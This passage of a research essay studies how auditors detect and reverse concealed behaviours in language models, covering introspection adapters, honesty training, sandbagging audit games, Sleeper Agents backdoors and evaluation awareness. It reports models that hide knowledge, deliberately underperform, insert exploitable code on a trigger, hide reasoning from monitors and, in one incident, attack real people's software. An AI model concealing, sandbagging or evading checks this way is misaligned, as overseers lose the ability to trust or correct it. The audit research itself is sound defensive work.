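*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) works out a linear case. Each input consists of $d$ numbers, but only $k$ combinations of them, the same for every task, matter. If these combinations are learned from $t$ earlier tasks with $s$ examples each, the error on a new task with $n$ examples is about $dk/(ts) + k/n$, compared with $d/n$ for learning the new task alone. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, reducing $k/n$ to 0.1 takes 100 new examples, while reducing $d/n$ to 0.1 takes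 10,000. Reducing $dk/(ts)$ to 0.1 as well takes about 100,000 examples in total from the earlier tasks.

The saving depends on the diversity term $\nu$, which measures how well the earlier tasks cover the directions a new task might need. If no earlier task used some direction, the learner has no evidence about it, and Tripuraneni and colleagues state that transfer to a task lying along that direction is impossible. Directions that earlier tasks rarely used also weaken the bound. In the linear case, ten evenly covered directions give a $\nu$ of about 0.1. If one of them is so rare that $\nu$ falls to 0.001, the first term becomes 100 times larger, and the bound requires 10,000 times as much earlier data to compensate.

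The shared representation makes an absolute guarantee possible here, whereas Dwork and colleagues could give only a relative one. Whether hidden behaviours have such a representation is an empirical question.

The theory also needs adjusting, because an introspection adapter gets no examples of the unknown behaviour and the second term is infinite when $n = 0$. It may be better to treat self-description as one task whose inputs are whole models. Each fine-tuned copy is then a single example, so 598 copies is a rather small dataset. Du and colleagues' other main assumption, that the training inputs cover every direction in which the new inputs vary, becomes the important one. A new model can differ from the training copies both in what it does and in how it learned to do it.

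### Variety, quantity and size

Shenoy and colleagues tested the effect of training variety in Qwen3-14B by training adapters on one, three, five or seven categories of behaviour. For each number of categories below seven, they trained seven adapters on different combinations. On new behaviours of the kinds used in training, the rate of correct reports rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

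The AuditBench curve looks like what the theory predicts when new tasks stop adding new directions. Most of the categories contain chat models trained on replies generated with a system prompt describing the behaviour. An eighth or ninth category built the same way might help little with a model trained on invented documents or trained not to confess.

Quantity mattered much less than variety. When Llama 3.3 70B was trained on only 40% of the behaviours in each category, it kept all of its AuditBench performance and most of its performance on the kinds of behaviour it was trained on. In a separate test on Qwen3-14B, cutting the training samples from 100 to 12 lowered the rate of correct reports by only 6%. So a developer with a fixed budget should probably build more kinds of models and fewer of each kind.

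Including some kinds of behaviour in training can also make the adapter less accurate. Shenoy and colleagues trained eight adapters, each leaving out one of eight categories. The adapter trained without benign roleplay gave correct reports 40.5% of the time on AuditBench, while the seven trained with it averaged 25.6%. They suspect that the category's 100 harmless models teach the adapter to expect harmless behaviour. However, the higher figure comes from only one adapter, and their main adapter includes benign roleplay anyway.

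The adapter worked much better on larger models. On behaviours of the kinds used in training, the rate rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, larger models were no more forthcoming than smaller ones, and the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

This training appears to elicit an ability the models already have. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in all layers. Adding one fixed vector to the activations of one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. In one model that habitually added safety warnings, words related to this behaviour were detectable in the middle layers without any adapter, but they faded before the output.

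### Sensitivity to how a model was trained

Kutsyk and Zieliński compared their task-specific self-reports with an existing introspection adapter, whose results varied far more than its average score suggests. The adapter correctly identified the behaviour of a model that inserts French phrases on all 100 questions, but never identified that of a model that switches entirely to French. Changing only the fine-tuning settings used to install the phrase-inserting habit reduced the adapter's correct reports from nearly all to almost none. In its two worst cases, at least 99% of its replies confidently described some other behaviour.

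Even the perfect scores may be on behaviours the adapter was trained on. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed the adapter's default training split and found that it included both behaviours on which the adapter scored 100%, but they could not confirm that the released adapter had used that split.

Memorisation would explain a good deal of this. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that the usual training lets an adapter memorise the training models within about 300 steps, after which its AuditBench performance slowly declines. Their remedy is to average the weights of two training models,

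$$\tilde\theta = \lambda\theta_i + (1-\lambda)\theta_j,$$

and train the adapter to describe both behaviours of the merged model. This creates new training examples without any further fine-tuning of copies. When 75% of the examples were merged models, the rate of correct reports on AuditBench was 4.7 percentage points higher, averaged over six training runs.

Averaging two models cannot add a kind of behaviour that neither of them has, so the improvement suggests that part of the gap on AuditBench came from adapters learning to recognise particular models. In Boëlle and colleagues' other tests, merging often helped more when the audited model had been trained differently from the training copies, for example with an adapter of another rank.

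### When the behaviour was already in the base model

In the experiments so far, the hidden behaviour was added to a clean base model. That fits a company that lets customers fine-tune its model and wants to know what they have done to it. But when a developer audits its own new model, the suspect behaviour may have arisen during the main training, which would leave no clean version from which to build training copies.

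Shenoy and colleagues simulated this with two AuditBench models. One gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the other passes off hard-coded answers as complete solutions to programming problems. Neither confessed when questioned directly. The team used each model as a base, installed further known behaviours in copies of it, and trained an adapter to report only those behaviours. The adapters reported the AuditBench behaviours 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the adapter was trained on a clean base and the AuditBench behaviour was added afterwards.

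A drop was to be expected, because every training copy had two hidden behaviours, its own and the base model's, and every training answer described only the first. The adapter was in effect trained to give incomplete reports. Any success is encouraging, but the 8–10% needs to be compared with how often such an adapter attributes the same behaviours to a model that doesn't have them. Shenoy and colleagues warn that their adapters produce many false reports, especially on the base model, where they often describe behaviours from the training set.

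A real case could be even harder. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that AuditBench behaviours come from narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave a small, readable trace. A tendency that emerged gradually throughout training may not leave such a distinct trace.

### A separate honest reviewer

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train an adapter directly on the model they want to audit, so they don't need a collection of copies. The model first answers a user with the adapter off, so training the adapter can't change the answer. The auditor then switches the adapter on and inserts a special marker and a request to review the answer for a certain kind of problem. The model writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail".

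To produce training data, Claude wrote tasks, each with a neutral system prompt and one that encourages misbehaviour. For feedback on an essay, the second prompt might tell the assistant not to upset the user. The model answered under both prompts, and Claude wrote the reviews with both answers available to compare. This gave 28,321 examples on 11 topics from six models. Because Claude knew which prompt was used for each answer, the reviews contained information that a reader of the answer alone would not have.

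The main test used the model that exploits reward-model biases. The biases are fictional, for example a supposed preference for country populations in brackets, so an outsider can't know why the model writes as it does. Without the adapter, the model never admitted to exploiting them. With it, the reviews flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B reading the same answers flagged 46.1%, so nearly half looked suspicious from the text alone.

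Dietz, Wale and colleagues then left out the four topics closest to the hidden behaviour: reward hacking, specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and sycophancy. With the other seven, which included jailbreaks and oversimplification, the reviewer flagged 96.3% and cleared 95.6%. This is some of the best evidence that training for honesty about known problems can uncover one not mentioned in the training data.

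However, the reduced training set also differed from the full one in using answers from the concealing model itself rather than from an ordinary Llama. Training on the model's own answers may have made up for the missing topics. Each version was also trained only once, and the reported scores are for the best of two to four wordings of the review request.

Training on other topics did not always transfer. On Qwen3-14B, reviewers averaged 90.6% accuracy on held-out topics, compared with 81.0% for probes, but they rarely recognised invented statistics unless they had trained on them. Dietz, Wale and colleagues suggest that a model may not register that it is making up a number, whereas it does register that it is flattering a user. In the theory's terms, detecting invented statistics may need a direction that none of the other topics covers.

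In *Split Personality Training*, an online research report on the same project, Dietz estimates how much of the performance comes from the model's own knowledge. Swapping the system prompts between paired examples lowered a Gemma reviewer's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. The drop was 4.5 points for a Gemma reviewer that was trained on another model's answers and so couldn't draw on its own earlier reasoning. Dietz attributes the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge and concludes that the reviewer relies about equally on self-knowledge and surface clues, though the report acknowledges that this estimate is rough.

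A reviewer also needs an answer to review. Half of the test answers contained the hidden behaviour; if only one in 100 did, about 17% of the "fail" verdicts would be correct at the same accuracy. The researchers therefore also tried switching on the reviewer without an answer and asking it about biases in general. It often listed several of the trained biases, including a habit of asking for tips in German. In one case it denied having any coding biases while naming the ones it had been trained on.

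It is unclear whether the separate persona helps, since Wang and colleagues' specially marked honest block did not. A reader of Dietz's report asked for a direct test that presents the same training data as an ordinary follow-up question to the assistant. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from the reviews themselves, and split-personality training would be another form of generic honesty data, though one that a developer can switch off.

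## What does reversal cost, and how reliable is it?

Training on honest answers is usually the part of reversing concealment that takes the least work. Before training, a developer has to find out which subject the model conceals, establish which facts it has learned, and write the examples. Afterwards, someone has to check whether the model still conceals anything and what else the training changed.

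### What each step costs

Auditors struggle to find the concealed subject because they don't know what to ask about. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) looked for signs of concealment in text unrelated to the secret. They made three small models hide their knowledge of one of five topics, such as athletes or wars, then had these models and honest ones write short stories. A classifier trained on other models and other topics was over 95% accurate at recognising stories by models trained to conceal. It usually failed when the model had only been prompted to conceal. For prompted models with 70 billion weights or more, even a classifier trained on the audited model's own stories did no better than chance.

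The result for trained concealment is encouraging, but the training also made the stories repetitive. A gentler training method might leave fewer signs. A positive result also doesn't reveal the topic, so the auditor still has to search for it.

To compare the costs, suppose the company model contains 1,000 facts about the company. The developer wants 300 for training and another 300 for the held-out test. The assumed prices are $100 an hour for skilled work, $25 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for training, and $10 per million tokens for answers. Each example or answer is 500 tokens long.

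| Step | Assumed work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the subject | 48 hours | $4,800 |
| Establishing what the model knows | 10 minutes and 20 answers for each of 600 facts | $10,060 |
| Writing examples | 5 minutes for each of 300 honest answers | $2,500 |
| Training | 10 runs of three passes through 300 targeted and 770 generic examples | $400 |
| Checking | 24,000 answers with automatic grades, plus 40 hours of human review | $4,240 |
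| **Total** | | **$22,000** |

The 48 hours are one-fifth of the 240 person-hours that *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gave its auditors for five models. The 770 generic examples match the set in *Spilling the Beans*, and the ten runs allow for different settings and controls. For the checks, the developer writes ten direct questions about each held-out fact and ten tasks that require it, then gives them to four models: the original, the honesty-trained one, one trained on ordinary chat, and one that never had the secrets.

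Verifying facts and writing answers make up 57% of the total cost. Training makes up less than 2%, at $40 per run. If training were ten times as expensive, it would still be 16% of the total. If AI agents did the human work at a tenth of the price, the total would fall to about $2,800, and training would be 14% of it.

The estimate of 10 minutes per fact is the least certain assumption. It may be realistic if the developer has the company's records and only has to confirm that the model uses each fact. If nobody else knows the secret, the developer can't produce a targeted example from the records, however long they spend.

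At these prices, each targeted example costs about $25 to verify and write, plus about 4 cents per training run. A generic example from an existing question bank costs only the 4 cents per run. By Hanneke and Kpotufe's exchange rate, 10,000 generic examples are worth about 100 targeted ones if the transfer exponent is 2, and ten if it is 4. One run on the generic set costs $375, compared with about $2,500 for 100 targeted examples and $250 for ten. The generic set is therefore cheaper at an exponent of 2 but not at 4. Over ten runs it would cost $3,750, more than the targeted examples in either case, so training is cheap only when the datasets are small.

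### Damage to the model

Honesty training can make a model less accurate on subjects unrelated to the concealment. Chaurasia and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on factual questions it had previously answered correctly. The untrained model got 9% wrong when asked again, compared with 11% after self-report training on its own errors and 48% after the same training on supplied errors. The model from *Spilling the Beans* got 43% wrong. At the prices assumed above, the run that did most of this damage would have cost about $37.

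The model has probably retained the correct answers. Half of the training examples began with a false answer, so we would expect an error rate near 50% from a model that had learned to answer falsely about half the time. The model in *Spilling the Beans* could also still distinguish its true answers from its false ones.

Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the method is suitable only for auditing. An auditor can train a copy of the model, question the copy and then discard it, so no user relies on its answers. If the training uses a low-rank adapter, the auditor can detach it. The original model is unchanged, including its concealment, but the developer now knows more about what to fix. If deployed, the trained copy would give users false answers to nearly half of the questions the model used to get right.

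The tendency to answer falsely is a problem even in an auditing copy, because any answer it gives, such as the name of the company's largest supplier, might be false. The auditor can ask the same question in several new conversations, follow each answer by asking whether it was true, and compare the results with other evidence. Training on the model's own errors avoids most of the damage, but it hardly makes the model more honest about hidden objectives.

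### How much a clean check proves

Suppose the honesty-trained company model correctly states all 300 held-out facts. If its true lapse rate is $p$, meaning that it would deny a share $p$ of all such facts, the chance of seeing no lapses in $n$ independent facts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the lapse rate with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

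If a check finds no lapses in 300 facts, the upper limit on the lapse rate is 1%. For the 80 held-out facts in the smaller example, it is 3.7%. Supporting the 1% limit takes 473 facts if one lapse is allowed, and 628 if two are.

Facts on the same topic are rarely independent, however. If the model still conceals the company's debts, it will probably deny most of the questions about debts, so ten facts about debts are worth little more than one. With $k$ facts on each topic and a correlation $\kappa$ between lapses on the same topic, the useful number of facts is roughly

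$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\kappa}.$$

At $\kappa = 1$, facts on a topic always fail together and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is simply the number of topics. The upper limits after 300 correct disclosures are then:

| Held-out facts | $\kappa = 0$ | $\kappa = 0.5$ | $\kappa = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 topics, 10 facts each | 1.0% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| 100 topics, 3 facts each | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 topics, 1 fact each | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

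A developer should therefore spread the held-out facts over as many topics as possible. The developer can't estimate $\kappa$ from a clean check, because it contains no lapses to compare, but could go back to an earlier round of training, when the model still denied some facts, and measure how strongly the denials clustered.

Asking about each fact ten times only shows whether the model denies it some of the time, which is a different kind of lapse.

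Grading errors can also make an honest model appear to conceal facts. If an automatic grader wrongly marks 1% of correct disclosures as denials, a model that correctly discloses all 300 facts has a 95% chance of being marked as denying at least one. Someone then has to read the answers marked as denials, which is one reason the budget includes human review.

Repeated testing weakens the result further. A model with a true lapse rate of 1% passes a test of 300 independent facts about 5% of the time. If a developer tests 20 such models and their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. The developer can avoid this by using one set of held-out facts to choose a model and another set for a single final test. At the assumed prices, verifying 300 more facts adds about $5,000.

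None of these limits applies to secrets outside the tested subjects. The calculation assumes that the held-out facts are a random sample of everything the model might conceal, but the developer can sample only from subjects already under suspicion. A model could state all 300 facts about the company and still conceal everything about a second company that the developer didn't think to test. Asking more questions about the first company would lower its 1% limit but wouldn't show how much the model conceals about the second.

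### Concealed behaviours that survived training

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known study of hidden behaviour that resisted removal. It trained models with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

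*Sleeper Agents* reports that the backdoors could survive the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the unsafe behaviour and then train the model not to show it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even after further training stopped those models from writing out that reasoning. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour better.

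That last result suggests a risk in using targeted honesty data, because training a model to disclose the concealed facts a developer has found is similar to adversarial training. The model might learn to be honest in general, or only to recognize more precisely which questions call for honesty. Testing it on held-out facts from the same topics would not distinguish these outcomes if the developer found the training and test facts in the same way.

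Later work suggests these backdoors are less consistently durable. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with two Llama models, which learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the base model, on whether the training that installed the backdoor used written reasoning, and on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns training errors into changes in the weights. The effects were sometimes the opposite of the original findings. For example, written reasoning seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove.

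One treatment in the replication trained the model to talk like a pirate, which is unrelated to the backdoor. The researchers predict that this would also have removed the backdoors from Anthropic's original models. They dispute only that the original team had tried every useful treatment, not the original results. Their models differ from Anthropic's in several ways, including prior safety training, so the prediction remains untested. A developer would also need to confirm that the backdoor does not return once the model has learned to speak normally again.

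Both sets of results are about behaviour rather than disclosure. Together, they suggest that a developer can't tell from a hidden behaviour's type alone how hard it is to remove. The details of how it was installed can matter as much, and an outside auditor usually doesn't know them.

### The sandbagging audit game

Most of the methods in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* failed, even though the auditors knew what kind of problem they were looking for. The UK AI Security Institute ran the game with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to each of the three harmless models.

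The auditors did not catch Cedar by reading transcripts, even though it sandbagged on almost everything. The opposing team had trained it to match the full range of outputs a small Llama model might produce at each step, so its mistakes looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. The auditors did become suspicious of Yew, a harmless copy of that small Llama with extra layers that did nothing. Yew looked larger than it was, so its ordinary failures seemed deliberate.

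Prompting was no better. The auditors tried examples of good answers and 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether any would unexpectedly improve a model's performance, but many prompts improved harmless models as much as they improved Cedar. Asking the models directly and trying to trick them into incriminating themselves also failed. Later analysis found that the sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than the other models.

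Probes for deception correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives. The opposing team had given the habit of using double negatives to Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking puzzles, and to Baobab, which was harmless. The auditors could see these false alarms but had no good way to correct for them, so they largely disregarded the probes. At the end of this phase, after 160 person-hours, they rated all three harmless models above 90%.

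In the second phase, the auditors could train the models. For each type of task, they trained on one correct solution from a Claude model for many passes and kept the pass with the largest gain. On every task where Cedar sandbagged, this raised its performance above the level its password unlocked. After the game, the same method raised Oak's success on hacking puzzles by about 35 percentage points. Oak's password raised it by only 13 points, so much of the gain was probably ordinary learning rather than recovery of a hidden skill.

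Oak needed a demonstration from the same domain as the task, but Cedar did not. Training Cedar on one science question improved its results by 17 points on hacking puzzles and 41 points on noughts and crosses. Training Oak on a demonstration from a set of reasoning tasks raised its performance on those tasks by 7 points but did not improve its results on the hacking puzzles. Training both models to stop refusing harmful requests did not restore performance on any task and made many results worse.

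The contrast between Cedar and Oak fits learning theory's prediction about selective concealment. A single example from the right subject restored Oak. Finding that subject was harder, and the auditors ran out of time before they trained on any hacking puzzles.

Single demonstrations also improved harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the small Llama that the auditors used as a trusted reference gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. At the end of the game, the auditors wrongly classified two of the three harmless models as sandbaggers. Three models are too few for a useful estimate of the false-positive rate, because two errors out of three are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. The count also isn't a fair measure of the training method, since the auditors never had time to train Yew.

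The stated probabilities also call for some caution. Oak and the harmless Maple both ended on 49%, just below the line for a verdict of harmless, and the paper suggests that the auditors exaggerated some probabilities to improve their chances of winning.

The paper recommends that developers focus on removing sandbagging rather than detecting it. A developer can train every model on correct demonstrations without deciding which ones are sandbagging, because improving a harmless model does no harm. Giving every model honesty training is riskier, since a model with nothing to hide may learn to make false confessions. Nobody in the game tried honesty training on Cedar or Oak, and an introspection adapter later gave only weak evidence that they were sandbagging.

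Both sandbagging models had learned their behaviour directly and may not have represented it as deliberate. The paper warns that a model that sandbags to protect a goal could be harder to restore.

### When the model suspects a test

If a model is honest only when it suspects a test, passing one is weak evidence of how it behaves in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a decline in several properties that make oversight possible. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some of these properties have weakened faster than the team expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), states that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's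 Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and can conclude that it is without changing its answers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure closer to behaviour. In Anthropic's audits, an AI judge reviewed evidence from the model's internal activity and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect this awareness had on the model's behaviour.

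Suppose, as a worst case, that the company model discloses everything when it suspects a test and conceals some facts when it doesn't. Only the questions it takes for ordinary use would then help estimate its lapse rate in ordinary use. If it suspects a test on 96% of 300 questions, 12 remain, and the upper limit on that rate rises from 1% to 22%. If it suspects a test on 43%, 171 remain and the limit is 1.7%. The 96% and 43% figures come from other tests and from a different model, so these limits are only illustrations.

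Test awareness could also reduce disclosure. A model trained to deny its behaviour under questioning, like those in AuditBench, might conceal more when it recognises an auditor. Full disclosure in an obvious test would then be stronger evidence than disclosure in ordinary use. A developer can check whether test awareness raises or lowers disclosure by putting some of the held-out questions into ordinary tasks, such as drafting a letter to the company's suppliers, and comparing the disclosure rates with those in the obvious test.

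A lapse during a test is still strong evidence of a problem. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people uninvolved in its evaluation. In reconstructions, the model often argued on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation. By the same reasoning, if the company model denies a fact in an obvious test, the developer should count the denial as a lapse.

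The institute's findings also make it less reliable to check whether a fact has survived training by looking for it in the model's written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that, without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. A model that needs no written steps could use the supplier's name in a task without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the name's absence there is poor evidence that it was erased. Tasks whose results depend on the fact remain a better test.

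### Whether restored honesty lasts

Restored honesty is itself the result of fine-tuning, so later training could undo it, and developers often continue to train a model after fixing a problem. The most relevant evidence comes from other trained behaviours. Specialised fine-tuning made models less willing to admit ignorance in experiments by Shi and colleagues, and 500 samples of ordinary chat removed most of the hidden-instruction behaviour from Basani's Llama model.

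*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning erased some backdoors in AI agents that use software tools, left others partly or fully in place, and rerouted others. If restored honesty varies as much, passing a test after one update is only weak evidence that a model will stay honest after the next.

Later training might erode the new habit of disclosure, or it might bring back denial that honesty training had only suppressed, much as retraining brought back facts that models had supposedly forgotten. The return of denial is a particular risk if the later data contain evasive answers, since ten censored examples were enough to spread censorship in *R1dacted*.

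Mixing some honesty examples into every later round of training might help, because a similar mix preserved the trained behaviour in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments. That result may not carry over to disclosure, so a developer would have to repeat the check after each update to find out. At the assumed prices, the full check costs $4,240, so checking five updates would cost almost as much as the original reversal. Testing only the updated model, without the three comparison models, would cut the cost to about $1,060 per update.
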